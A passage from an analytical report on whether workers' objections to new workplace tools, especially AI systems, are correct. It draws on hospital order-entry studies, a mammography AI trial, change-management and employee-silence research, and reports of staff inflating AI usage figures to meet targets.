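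Han and colleagues described several ways the new arrangements had slowed treatment. Staff used to order drugs while a child was still on the way, but now they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. An order that once took seconds to write took a minute or two to enter. The hospital had also moved intensive care drugs to a central pharmacy around the same time, and it launched the system without ready-made sets of orders for intensive care, which Seattle's staff had prepared in advance.

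These differences suggest that the way Pittsburgh introduced the system did more harm than the software itself. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two studies covered different kinds of patients, and Pittsburgh's "after" period lasted only five months, through a winter. But a third children's hospital, at Stanford, later reported that its death rate fell by about 20% after it introduced computerised ordering.

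If a nurse in Pittsburgh had warned in 2002 that the new system would kill children, the warning would have been accurate about that hospital but misleading about the product. An executive who called the vendor's other customers might have heard that the system worked well and dismissed the warning. An employer investigating such a warning should therefore ask what staff can no longer do, such as order a drug before the ambulance arrives, as well as whether the software works as designed.

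### Breast cancer screening

Experts had good reasons to doubt AI in breast cancer screening, but a large trial later contradicted those doubts. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and several companies offered AI systems to take over some of this work. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* and concluded that it did not yet justify using AI in screening. In the largest studies they found, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

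Automation bias was another worry. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues tested AI in a working Swedish screening programme. They randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram first. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to guide them. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. In the AI group, 1.5% of women were called back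 and turned out not to have cancer, compared with 1.4% in the other group.

A higher detection rate can mean that doctors are finding harmless growths, so the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often aggressive. The final results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure.

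The evidence available in 2021 justified the earlier doubts, but they proved wrong for this tool in this programme. This was partly because the trial tested a different arrangement from the one the reviewers had found inadequate. Most of the earlier studies compared radiologists with AI working alone, while in MASAI a radiologist still read every image. The tools had also improved.

The findings of the radiologists' experiment on automation bias also still hold. The readers in Sweden were mostly experienced, and their AI system was usually right. A hospital with junior staff and a weaker tool could get a worse result. The trial was not designed to show whether radiologists would lose their unaided skill over several years. Freeman and colleagues were researchers reviewing a technology, not employees resisting one, so the case is a better example of how to settle a doubt than of worker reluctance.

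### The objections nobody remembers

An outage, a humiliating reversal or a rise in deaths gets reported, while the many deployments in which staff grumble for a month and then get used to the tool go unreported. Anyone who learns about worker reluctance from case histories is therefore looking mostly at tools that went wrong and asking what people said about them beforehand.

Suppose employers introduce 1,000 tools, 100 of which have a serious fault, and ask one worker about each. As in the earlier example, 36% of the workers with faulty tools and 3% of those with sound ones raise specific, checkable objections, which makes 36 correct objections and 27 mistaken ones. If only the faulty tools make the news, readers will hear about the 36 workers who were right and none of the 27 who were wrong, so specific objections will seem to be always right.

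There was no such objection to the other 64 faulty tools. Some will be remembered as failures that nobody saw coming. For others, journalists will find an employee who says afterwards that the problem was obvious. That employee may have known all along, but only something they wrote at the time can confirm it.

Successful objections can also disappear from the record. If a hospital fixes a dosing tool because a pharmacist spotted an error on the first day, no patient is harmed and nobody writes about it. Cedars-Sinai may have avoided deaths or lost years of safer prescribing when it withdrew its ordering system, and its history looks the same either way. Case histories therefore can't show how often workers are right, and we can't be sure whether they overstate or understate it. They can show how a particular failure happened and who was in a position to see it, as in Pittsburgh.

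### A database of workplace incidents

Collecting as many incidents as possible and classifying them all by the same rules can reduce the influence of a few famous stories. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) does this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI that draws mostly on news reports. The researchers used an AI model to sort 1,256 incidents from 2013 to 2025, and it classified 286 as having happened at work. They could match 214 of those to specific tasks, such as researching case law.

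They then surveyed 202 workers familiar with such tasks about the traits they would want in an AI system, using 12 pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. For each incident, the researchers used the AI model to assess from news reports whether the system had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if it had shown the opposite one. By this method, they attributed 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%, to a mismatch between the traits workers wanted and those the system showed.

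In legal work, the typical problem was a system that was too imaginative and invented court cases. In human resources, the typical system was fast and definitive when staff wanted it to be explainable and open to challenge. Amazon's software for managing its Flex delivery drivers, for example, dismissed people largely on measures of punctuality and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. Incidents involving systems that were too fast became less common over the years, while those involving systems that were too imaginative increased after 2022, as generative AI spread. None of the incidents came from a system that was too explainable or too open to challenge.

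Listening to staff would not necessarily have prevented 84% of workplace incidents. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the mismatched tasks, was that workers wanted a precise system and got a "basic" one. Almost any error can be described as a lack of precision, and almost anyone would prefer a precise tool, so this category is weak evidence of knowledge particular to workers. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues checked samples of the AI model's classifications and found that human reviewers nearly always agreed with them. But the reviewers also knew that an incident had occurred, and it is easy to see afterwards which trait was to blame.

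The study also lacks a comparison with tools that caused no incidents, and nobody has measured what share of those tools had traits that workers disliked. If 80% did, the likelihood ratio would be 84 ÷ 80, or about 1.05, and discovering such a mismatch should barely change an employer's mind about whether a tool is faulty. If 40% did, the ratio would be 2.1, about the same as for one vague complaint in the earlier example.

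De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the mismatches to developers, because the 197 developers they surveyed preferred the trait that workers did not want. The surveyed developers had not built the systems in the incidents, so the finding reflects a general difference in preferences, with developers valuing speed and efficiency more than workers do. This gives employers a practical reason to ask staff what they need from a tool before buying it.

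The workers in the survey were not the people involved in the incidents, and the researchers did not record whether anyone had objected beforehand. A researcher could search the 214 incidents for dated warnings, such as emails, union letters or entries in a fault log. That would show how many of the incidents followed a warning. Finding out how often such warnings are right would also require the complaints about tools that turned out to be fine, which only employers have.

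## Studies of resistance in organisational change

For a long time, researchers in change management, the study of how organisations get staff to adopt new tools or ways of working, mostly asked how to overcome objections and seldom asked whether the objections were correct. Their work gave employers little reason to keep records of staff complaints that proved mistaken, and few employers do. Since the 1990s, critics within the field have argued that managers who call an objection "resistance" tend to stop listening to it. The critics have a good case, but it is easy to overstate.

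### The Harwood pyjama factory

The first major study of resistance to organisational change took place in 1947 at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. The psychologist Kurt Lewin had advised the company since 1939 on its low output and high staff turnover. Lester Coch, Harwood's personnel manager, and John French, its consultant and a former student of Lewin's, tested whether workers would accept a new job design and piece rate more readily if they helped to plan them (Coch and French, *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, 1948).

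| Group | How managers introduced the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Announced the new job and piece rate, then took questions | Output fell and stayed low; 17% quit within 40 days |
| 13 folders | Explained the need for savings in detail; workers chose representatives to help design the job and set the rate | Output recovered in about two weeks; nobody quit |
| Two groups, of 8 and 7 | Gave the same explanation; every worker took part | Output recovered within days, then rose about 14% above its old level; nobody quit |

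The managers broke up the pressers' group after 32 days and scattered its members around the factory. Two and a half months later they brought the 13 remaining pressers back together for another new job, and this time let all of them help plan it. The group quickly reached the output managers wanted, which suggests that its members had not simply been difficult people. Burnes (2015) notes in *Understanding Resistance to Change* that Coch and French concluded that resistance comes from the context of a change and not from the individual.

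The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The groups were small, and the 17% who quit were three people. The researchers did not assign workers to groups at random, and the pressers were an odd comparison group. According to *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018), Lewin had already singled them out as a close-knit group that held down its output and turned on a member who produced too much.

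Desmond and Wilson also recovered the union's side. The workers had recently voted for the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union to negotiate their piece rates. Managers then changed those rates as part of an experiment. The union's William Gomberg said nobody had told the union about the experiment, though Harwood's chief executive thought this improbable. To show the participating groups why costs had to fall, managers held up two garments and said the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. Pyjama prices may have moved differently, but a union official would have known to ask for the sales records.

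The pressers filed grievances about the new piece rate. Coch and French reported that a check found the rate "a little loose", meaning slightly generous to the workers. If so, the grievances were mistaken, but the only account of the check comes from the managers who had set the rate. The study has no other evidence on whether the objections were right. It measured how fast workers reached a target chosen by management, so participation would have counted as a success even if the new rate had been unfair.

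French and others later repeated the experiment in a Norwegian footwear factory, where the union knew about it in advance. In results published in 1960, the groups that took part in decisions produced no more than those that did not. Desmond and Wilson suggest that this study and an earlier replication at other Harwood plants attracted less attention because they were less successful. The Norwegian result is a good reason to doubt that participation reliably raises output, but it doesn't show whether participation helps managers find faults in their plans, which neither the original experiment nor the Norwegian one was designed to measure.

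### From Lewin's forces to a list of remedies

Lewin thought that opposing forces hold any practice in place, some pushing towards change and others restraining it. To change the practice, a manager has to unfreeze it, move it and refreeze it in its new form. The manager can push harder or remove whatever is holding people back. At Harwood, Lewin recommended removing what held people back, starting by reducing pressure from supervisors.

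Dent and Goldberg (1999), in *Challenging "resistance to change"*, argue that Lewin used "resistance" to mean a force in the whole system that affected managers and employees equally, but that later writers increasingly treated it as a psychological trait of individual workers. *Resistance to change*, an early paper on how to analyse and prevent it, attributes resistance to poor information, self-justification, fear of the novel and attempts to defend present practice. It sensibly recommends free discussion of obstacles, but the causes listed in its abstract do not include the possibility that the change is a bad idea.

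Kotter and Schlesinger (1979), in *Choosing Strategies for Change*, gave four common reasons for resistance: self-interest, misunderstanding combined with a lack of trust, a different assessment of the change, and a low tolerance for change of any kind. They wrote that resistance is obviously good for the organisation if the resisters' assessment is more accurate than the managers', and that managers who always fight resistance are making a mistake.

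One of their examples is the president of a bank who received a staff analysis showing that the bank could lose up to $10 million on a group of property loans. The president reorganised the section responsible, but kept the analysis from nearly everyone in it to protect the bank's share price. The staff thought the president had gone mad. They had already begun a programme to reduce the losses, but the president did not know about it, and the reorganisation crippled it. Each side had information the other lacked, and a conversation might have shown them that they were working on the same problem.

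Kotter and Schlesinger then listed six methods for dealing with resistance. The right-hand column below is this report's inference about what each method would do to an accurate objection.

| Method | When they recommend it | Likely effect on an accurate objection |
|---|---|---|
| Education and communication | Staff lack information or have it wrong | Managers hear it only if they also listen |
| Participation and involvement | Managers lack information they need | It can change the plan |
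| Facilitation and support | Staff have trouble adjusting | Managers may mistake it for anxiety |
| Negotiation and agreement | A powerful group will lose out | The objector may drop it in return for a benefit |
| Manipulation and co-optation | Other methods won't work or cost too much | Managers get an endorsement instead |
| Coercion | Speed is essential and managers have the power | The objector goes quiet or leaves |

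They were frank about the last two methods. Managers who co-opt someone by offering a role in the project "do not want the advice of the co-opted", only the endorsement. Coercion, they wrote, is risky but can overcome any kind of resistance, which must include the kind they had just called good for the organisation. They advised managers to work out the reasons for resistance before choosing a method and, where they had a choice, to go slowly and involve more people. Managers who do this will probably hear about serious faults. But the list of methods is easier to remember than the advice to diagnose the resistance first, and managers can use five of the six methods without finding out whether the objection is true.

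Kotter and Schlesinger's examples also show how easily people can point to the motive behind an objection instead of answering it. When the president of one company proposed a new vice president for product planning, the existing vice presidents stood to lose power over new products. Each came up with six or seven reasons why the arrangement might not work, and the president eventually shelved it. Kotter and Schlesinger use the case to illustrate self-interest, and they are surely right about the motive, but they don't say what the reasons were or whether any were correct.

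### The argument against "resistance"

Dent and Goldberg concluded that the idea of resistance to change gets in the way of change and that managers should give it up. They argued that people resist losing pay, status or comfort, or being told to do something that won't work, rather than change itself. A manager who knows which of these is the problem can do something about it.

In *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence*, Piderit (2000) objects that the word "resistance" forces mixed reactions into one of two categories. A worker's beliefs, feelings and intentions about a change may conflict. Of the 12 professionals and managers Piderit interviewed about recent changes at work, four described lasting ambivalence and another five had been ambivalent at first. One middle manager had welcomed a restructuring around a new company-wide software system, and still thought it was needed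 after speaking out against the "behemoth project". The manager had become discouraged by colleagues' lack of commitment and planned to ask for the project to be cancelled if its leaders would not support it properly.

Twelve interviews can't show how common such reactions are, but a survey that asked this manager to choose between supporting and opposing the software would have missed the important part of the answer, that the project lacked support. An employer introducing an AI tool could lose the same information by sorting staff into adopters and resisters. Piderit expects ambivalent people to start more productive discussions than firm supporters or opponents, and recommends that managers begin a change with wide conversation instead of agreeing on a plan among themselves and then selling it.

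Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008) argue that the usual account of resistance favours the people leading a change by treating opposition as an irrational reaction in everyone else. In their view, resistance is partly a label that managers apply. A manager who expects resistance will hear a question about error rates as an attempt to stall, while a colleague might hear only a question. They argue that managers also cause some resistance themselves, for example by breaking earlier promises, giving poor reasons for the change or refusing to consider good alternatives. They add that resistance can be useful, since people who argue about a plan are paying attention to it and may improve it.

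*Decoding Resistance to Change*, published in Harvard Business Review, argues that managers who see resistance as a threat become defensive and push the change through, so they never hear about "missing pieces and faulty assumptions." Amazon's warehouse planners may have made this mistake when they attributed manual staffing changes to old habits. If a manager's message about packages circling the building is treated as resistance, an engineer has less reason to check the conveyor.

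### When the resisters are wrong

These critics corrected a real bias, but most of their evidence is cases and arguments. It can show that managers sometimes dismiss good objections, but not how often objections are good. Piderit argues that frivolous resistance is unlikely because people who speak out risk losing a promotion or their job. That is reasonable where managers punish dissent, but much less convincing where complaining is safe, or where a worker can discourage the owner from using a tool without openly refusing to use it.

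Ford and colleagues could fairly say that the owners of the Pakistani soccer-ball factories caused the cutters' reluctance by paying piece rates. But the cutters also misled the owners about the new die, which shows that an employer's conduct can lead workers to raise a false objection. Owners who believed the cutters would have kept wasting leather, but they would have missed the problem with the pay scheme if they had put the claims down to stubbornness.

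Workers can also sincerely misjudge a tool because of how they use it. Researchers from four universities studied a large online education company in China, where an AI tool suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class. Sales staff used it for only 20% of prospective students, according to CUHK Business School, and tended to save it for those least likely to enrol. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes a vicious circle in which staff distrusted the tool, so they gave it the least promising cases, and its poor results confirmed their distrust.

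The researchers made some of the staff use the tool for a time. Once staff could choose again, those who had been forced to use it used it almost 16% more than the control group. Their earlier reluctance was probably at least partly a mistake that they could not have discovered on their own, and asking for their opinion would only have recorded that mistake. The higher use doesn't prove that the tool picked better teachers, since staff may have kept using it out of habit. But the result supports making people try a low-risk tool on a fair range of cases, as long as someone measures the outcomes and staff can report what went wrong. The worst likely outcome here was a lost sale, whereas a hospital could not justify the same experiment with a tool that nurses said was recommending dangerous doses.

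Hood and Bartunek (2022), in *Encouraging employees' active feedback & participation when rolling out major changes*, offer a more careful version of the critics' position. They advise managers to care more about whether a response is active or passive than whether it is positive or negative, because an angry worker with a list of problems gives managers more useful information than a contented one who has asked no questions. They add that the objector must care about the organisation's interests. A manager can rarely verify this, but doesn't need to if an engineer can check whether the objection is correct.

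### Who loses power from a new system

Information systems researchers had meanwhile developed their own explanation of why people resist new software. In *Power, Politics, and MIS Implementation*, M. Lynne Markus (1983) studied a large company that installed a new financial information system. Accountants in each division had previously kept their own records of transactions and sent summaries to headquarters. The new system put the transactions into a single database controlled by the corporate accountants, who could now examine a division's figures without asking for them. The corporate accountants liked the system, but the divisional accountants fought it, and some kept up their old ledgers alongside it.

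Markus compared three explanations for the divisional accountants' resistance. If it came from their personalities or habits, replacing or retraining them should end it. If it came from bad software design, fixing the software should end it. If they resisted because the system moved power away from them, neither remedy would help much, and anyone in their position would be likely to resist as well. Markus favoured the third explanation, in which resistance depends on the fit between a system and the existing distribution of power. It explains better than the other two why two groups of trained accountants in one company reacted in opposite ways to the same software.

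Markus studied one company, but her idea applies readily to AI. Amazon's staffing software took decisions about people away from area managers and gave planners at headquarters who used it a view of the whole building. Markus would have predicted that the planners would like the software and the managers would not, even if it worked perfectly.

Markus's theory predicts who will object to a system, but not whether their objections are correct. The people who lose control of a task are often the ones who know it best. A divisional accountant who resents the central database may also be the only person who knows why an odd-looking payment is legitimate. The theory still helps an employer weigh objections. If the people who lose power complain and the people who gain it do not, the employer learns little about the system's quality, because roughly the same pattern would appear whether the system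 was good or bad. An objection from someone who gains power from the system is harder to explain by politics, so it is stronger evidence of a fault.

Suzanne Rivard and Liette Lapointe (2012), in *Information Technology Implementers' Responses to User Resistance*, asked what happens after people object. They collected 89 case studies of new computer systems, found 137 episodes of resistance in them, and coded how the people in charge had responded and whether the resistance then grew or shrank. They sorted the responses into four kinds:

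- **Inaction.** Managers did nothing, sometimes because they had not noticed the resistance. It usually continued or got worse.
- **Acknowledgment.** Managers noticed the resistance and let people know it, but did nothing further. This did little to reduce it.
- **Rectification.** Managers changed the system or the way people had to work with it. Resistance fell when the change dealt with what users were objecting to, and otherwise tended to persist or grow.
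- **Dissuasion.** Managers used pressure or persuasion to stop the resistance. Persuasion could work if users found it credible, while pressure had mixed results.

The finding about rectification is the most useful one for an employer. If lawyers complain that a chatbot invents court cases, a company that makes the chatbot faster spends money without fixing the problem. Even a manager who only wants the complaints to stop has to find out what they are about to choose the right repair.

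Falling resistance is a doubtful measure of success. Rivard and Lapointe recognise that resistance can be helpful when it signals a problem with the system. But they coded what happened to the resistance, and a manager who persuades a nurse to withdraw a correct warning reduces resistance just as effectively as one who corrects a false rumour. The responses were also not assigned at random. Managers may be more willing to repair a system when the fault is small and the users are already fairly cooperative, which would make rectification look more effective than it is.

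### Mandates and promises of productivity

Many employers now both order and persuade staff to use AI. The Washington Post, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), reported that some require staff to use a set number of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, or to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford told the newspaper that people can use many tokens without creating much value. The newspaper also reported that, according to research he co-authored, mandates may raise short-term productivity but later leave staff feeling devalued and working without commitment.

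Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* (2026) describes interviews by Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim with 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. Employees whose firms required them to use AI said their work had lost its meaning, which made them less keen to learn new skills. One hesitated to learn anything because it might be "outdated by next month."

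The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm that were nearly identical in size, practice area, pay and promotion structure. Both had the same AI tool, which the researchers called LawBot, for drafting contracts and nondisclosure agreements. In one division, the manager presented it to paralegals as a way to draft documents faster. The paralegals used it for their existing tasks and reported feeling like cogs in a machine. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks they found most boring and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals used LawBot 58% more and experimented with it 70% more. They began using it for legal research and case analysis, and lobbied to attend strategy meetings with the attorneys.

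The manager's choice of words can't be credited with the whole difference, because the second division also got formal training, weekly lunches to share lessons, question sessions with the vendor, mentoring and time set aside for trying out the tool. Karunakaran himself says that without such support, employees see the promise of better work as empty talk. There was also only one division on each side, so any other difference between the two managers could have mattered too. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the second division's whole approach to introducing the tool than for simply telling employees that it will enrich their jobs.

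The two figures also measure how much paralegals used LawBot, not how well it worked. If it drafted bad contracts, using it 58% more would be a problem. But the second manager's approach had an advantage that usage figures don't capture. Paralegals who try a tool on many kinds of work and compare notes every week are more likely to discover where it fails, and a question session with the vendor lets them report those failures. The first manager would have learned of them only when a faulty contract turned up.

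### Advice that loses information

The standard advice to communicate the benefits of a change early and often can do harm if managers start persuading staff before asking what they know. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an enthusiastic launch halves the number of vague complaints, whether the tool is faulty or sound. A complaint would still raise the employer's estimate of the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 18%, but a worker's silence would lower it only to 8%, rather than to 6% as it would have without the launch. The employer would probably feel more confident after hearing fewer complaints, even though silence would be weaker evidence that the tool was sound.

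Education that corrects a specific misunderstanding is different because it removes a false objection and leaves the true ones in place. For example, staff may believe that a transcription tool sends patients' records to an outside company when it doesn't. Managers have to know what staff believe before they can correct it, so here too they should ask questions first.

Participation preserves workers' knowledge only if it can change the decision. At Harwood, workers helped to design their jobs, but Desmond and Wilson found no sign that managers would have accepted a lower production target. Hood and Bartunek describe what can happen when staff notice such a limit. In 2003 Avinor, the company that runs Norway's state-owned airports, asked employees at all levels to help plan urgent savings, and the unions supported the effort. Support collapsed when the final plan included large layoffs and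 closures and left out what employees had said. The unions demanded an investigation of management's figures. By 2006 Avinor had carried out about 80% of the changes, but not the remaining ones, which were supposed to save the most money. Its managers lost the benefit of the employees' advice by ignoring it, and also lost the goodwill they had before they asked for it.

Yale University may face a version of this problem. Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union that represents 3,933 of Yale's clerical and technical workers, accuses the university in its report *Artificial University* of breaking a legal duty to involve these workers in introducing AI. The union also reports that AI has made some of their work less efficient and caused errors that affected the people they serve. It has an interest in the dispute because it expects AI to shrink its membership as workers leave and are not replaced. The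 university could investigate the reported errors without first settling the dispute over consultation or jobs.

Easy acceptance is also a poor guide. Hood and Bartunek describe a team of programmers who were enthusiastic about a new method for collecting accounts of how people used their software. A survey in the first week would have shown full support, but nobody had examined what the method would involve. When the accounts raised subjects the team disagreed on, members found reasons to avoid the method. They eventually went back to their old one, while still agreeing with the new one in principle.

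The adoption rate, the share of staff who use a tool, is the measure most likely to mislead, especially when managers make it a target. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant after the rule came in, so the rule did overcome some inertia. But monthly counts clustered at the 200-query minimum, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

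The company then revised its incentives and halved the target to 100, at different times in different branches, which let Gong and colleagues compare them. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the fall came from repeated or off-task queries, which staff no longer needed to reach the target. The number of genuine work queries barely changed. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%, perhaps because they had more time for customers, although the other changes to the incentives may have contributed.

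The company's improvement would have looked like a decline on a chart of AI adoption. Its managers could not have used even the corrected count to judge whether the assistant gave good answers, because an employee who got a wrong answer about a medical device and noticed the mistake would still have sent a genuine query.

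## Studies of silence and pretended use

A worker who catches an AI tool making a mistake may correct the mistake without telling anyone who could fix the tool. Employee silence, which means withholding a concern from people who could act on it, can keep them from hearing a correct objection. Targets for AI use make silence harder to detect, because staff who no longer trust a tool may keep running it to meet the target.

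### Why people keep concerns to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Most gave more than one reason for keeping quiet.

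| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
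| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

A promise not to punish anyone would therefore deal with only part of the problem. It wouldn't persuade someone who thinks managers will ignore the complaint, or who expects colleagues to stop sharing information with a "complainer".

More than a third of the employees had kept quiet about a boss's or colleague's performance, and a similar share about how the organisation worked. An objection to an AI tool can involve both subjects if the boss chose the tool. One man at an electronics firm said that all his colleagues shared his frustration with a faulty system, "but nobody in Texas is responding." Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that co-workers knew about the issue and also felt unable to raise it. A fault can therefore be well known among staff without executives ever hearing of it.

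Some people had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. A woman at a financial firm knew that a colleague had already raised the same concern, and that the boss had replied "you got what you deserved." A manager who treats one objector badly can silence people who have never objected.

The 85% figure includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, on any subject, and the interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes. Milliken and colleagues also did not check whether the concerns were correct. Their study shows that silence is common and gives the reasons for it, but it can't show how many employees know of a serious fault.

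People may also keep quiet when nobody has given them a reason to be afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. As quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they found that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" more than as fear. A blog summary of the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five such beliefs:

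- The boss identifies with the thing you want to criticise.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

The belief that workers need solid data before speaking up could be especially harmful with AI tools. A nurse who has seen a tool make the same error twice has useful evidence but can't calculate an error rate. An analyst with access to the tool's logs could, but may never know to look if the nurse waits for better data. Asking objectors for reasons helps to deter empty complaints, but an employer that does so should make clear that one or two examples are enough.

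The rule against embarrassing the boss can also keep workers from criticizing bad AI output. Huynh (2026), in *On the Death of Amazon's Writing Culture*, repeats a second-hand account of an Amazon meeting where a product manager presented a six-page document he was obviously reading for the first time. Nobody said so, because he was the most senior person there. The silence fits what Detert and Edmondson describe. Huynh, who worked at Amazon for almost 20 years, blames AI for making it easy to produce such documents without thinking.

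IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people who felt powerless were more likely to withhold concerns. The effect was much smaller when they thought their supervisor was open to input. But Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that a charade of participation can "close the door even more powerfully than out-and-out authoritarianism."

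### Nurses who fixed problems on the spot

Workers can also hide a fault unintentionally by dealing with it themselves. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which had a reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing medicines, broken equipment or wrong information, and the rest were errors.

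For 93% of the problems, the nurses got what they needed without telling anyone what had happened or looking into the cause. They took a further step for only the other 7%, though Tucker and Edmondson counted even drawing someone's attention to the problem as a further step.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was responsible for the supply did not learn of the shortage.

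The nurses worked hard, and nearly all of those observed for a full shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. They met a failure almost every hour, so if each report had taken ten minutes, reporting them all would have taken about an hour of an eight-hour shift. Most of the nurses interviewed took satisfaction in working around obstacles, and 70% believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone. According to a Harvard (2002) article on Tucker's research, the most experienced nurses were especially good at quick fixes, so the people who know most about a fault may also be the best at hiding it.

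Staff can easily treat AI errors the same way. A doctor who deletes an invented symptom from an AI-drafted note protects that patient, but the hospital's records may show only that the doctor used the tool, and the next doctor may not notice a similar error. The call workers in Allegheny County had a similar effect when they corrected many false risk scores one at a time, because the glitch that caused them remained.

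Tucker and Edmondson argue that the best employee for an organisation that wants to learn is a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the department responsible. They also observed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were physically present on the unit. An executive who knows an AI tool only through a dashboard misses the chance to hear about problems this way.

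### Why better units reported more errors

If silence is common, an employer can't judge a tool by counting complaints about it. Amy Edmondson ran into this difficulty in a 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She compared eight units in two hospitals, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Trained investigators counted the errors over six months by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Their counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

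Units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had more detected errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. Either good managers led their nurses to make more mistakes, or nurses on their units were more willing to reveal them.

Edmondson found support for the second explanation by separating the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because someone volunteered the information, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for those that also appeared in the chart review. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit,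 a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

The study shows that fear can produce a low error count, but these correlations are imprecise because it covered only eight units. Edmondson also acknowledged that it could not separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected, so the open units may not have been safer.

The same thing can happen with an AI tool. Suppose staff in one department notice 40 errors a month but report only four, because reports irritate their manager. A new manager thanks people for reports, so staff begin to report half of the errors they notice, and engineers use the reports to fix faults until only 20 errors a month remain. The company now gets ten reports a month instead of four, and an executive who looks only at the reports will think the tool has got worse, even though errors have halved.

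Sometimes complaints rise because the tool has got worse. To find out, the employer needs a measure that, like the chart review, doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. It could have someone check a random sample of the tool's output for errors every month. If the error rate stays the same or falls while complaints rise, people are probably reporting more. If both rise, the employer should look for a fault.

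### Targets that staff can meet without using the results

An employer can learn what staff think of a tool from how much they use it only if they are free to stop. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were running needless AI tasks to make their usage look higher. The company had recently begun to deploy MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents that carry out tasks in workplace software. According to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), employees said colleagues were using it for unnecessary activity that consumed more tokens. Amazon already had a weekly usage target for its developers, and internal leaderboards tracked how many tokens people used.

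Amazon told staff that these figures would not affect their performance evaluations, but several believed managers were watching them anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*. One said the tracking created "perverse incentives". The company later shut down a leaderboard called Kirorank and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

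These reports rely on a few unnamed employees, some of whom described what colleagues did, so they can't show how common pretended use was at Amazon. Surveys don't establish how common it is elsewhere either. *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026) cites a report that found almost one in three workers sabotaging their employer's AI plans in some form. But sabotage can include more than pretended use, and people who pretend to use AI in front of their managers may not admit it to a pollster.

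The usage records from the medical-device company with the 200-query quota are better evidence. Most of the repeated and off-task queries disappeared once the company cut the quota and changed its incentives, which suggests that staff had been sending them to meet the quota. Some of the repeated queries may have been retries after a bad answer.

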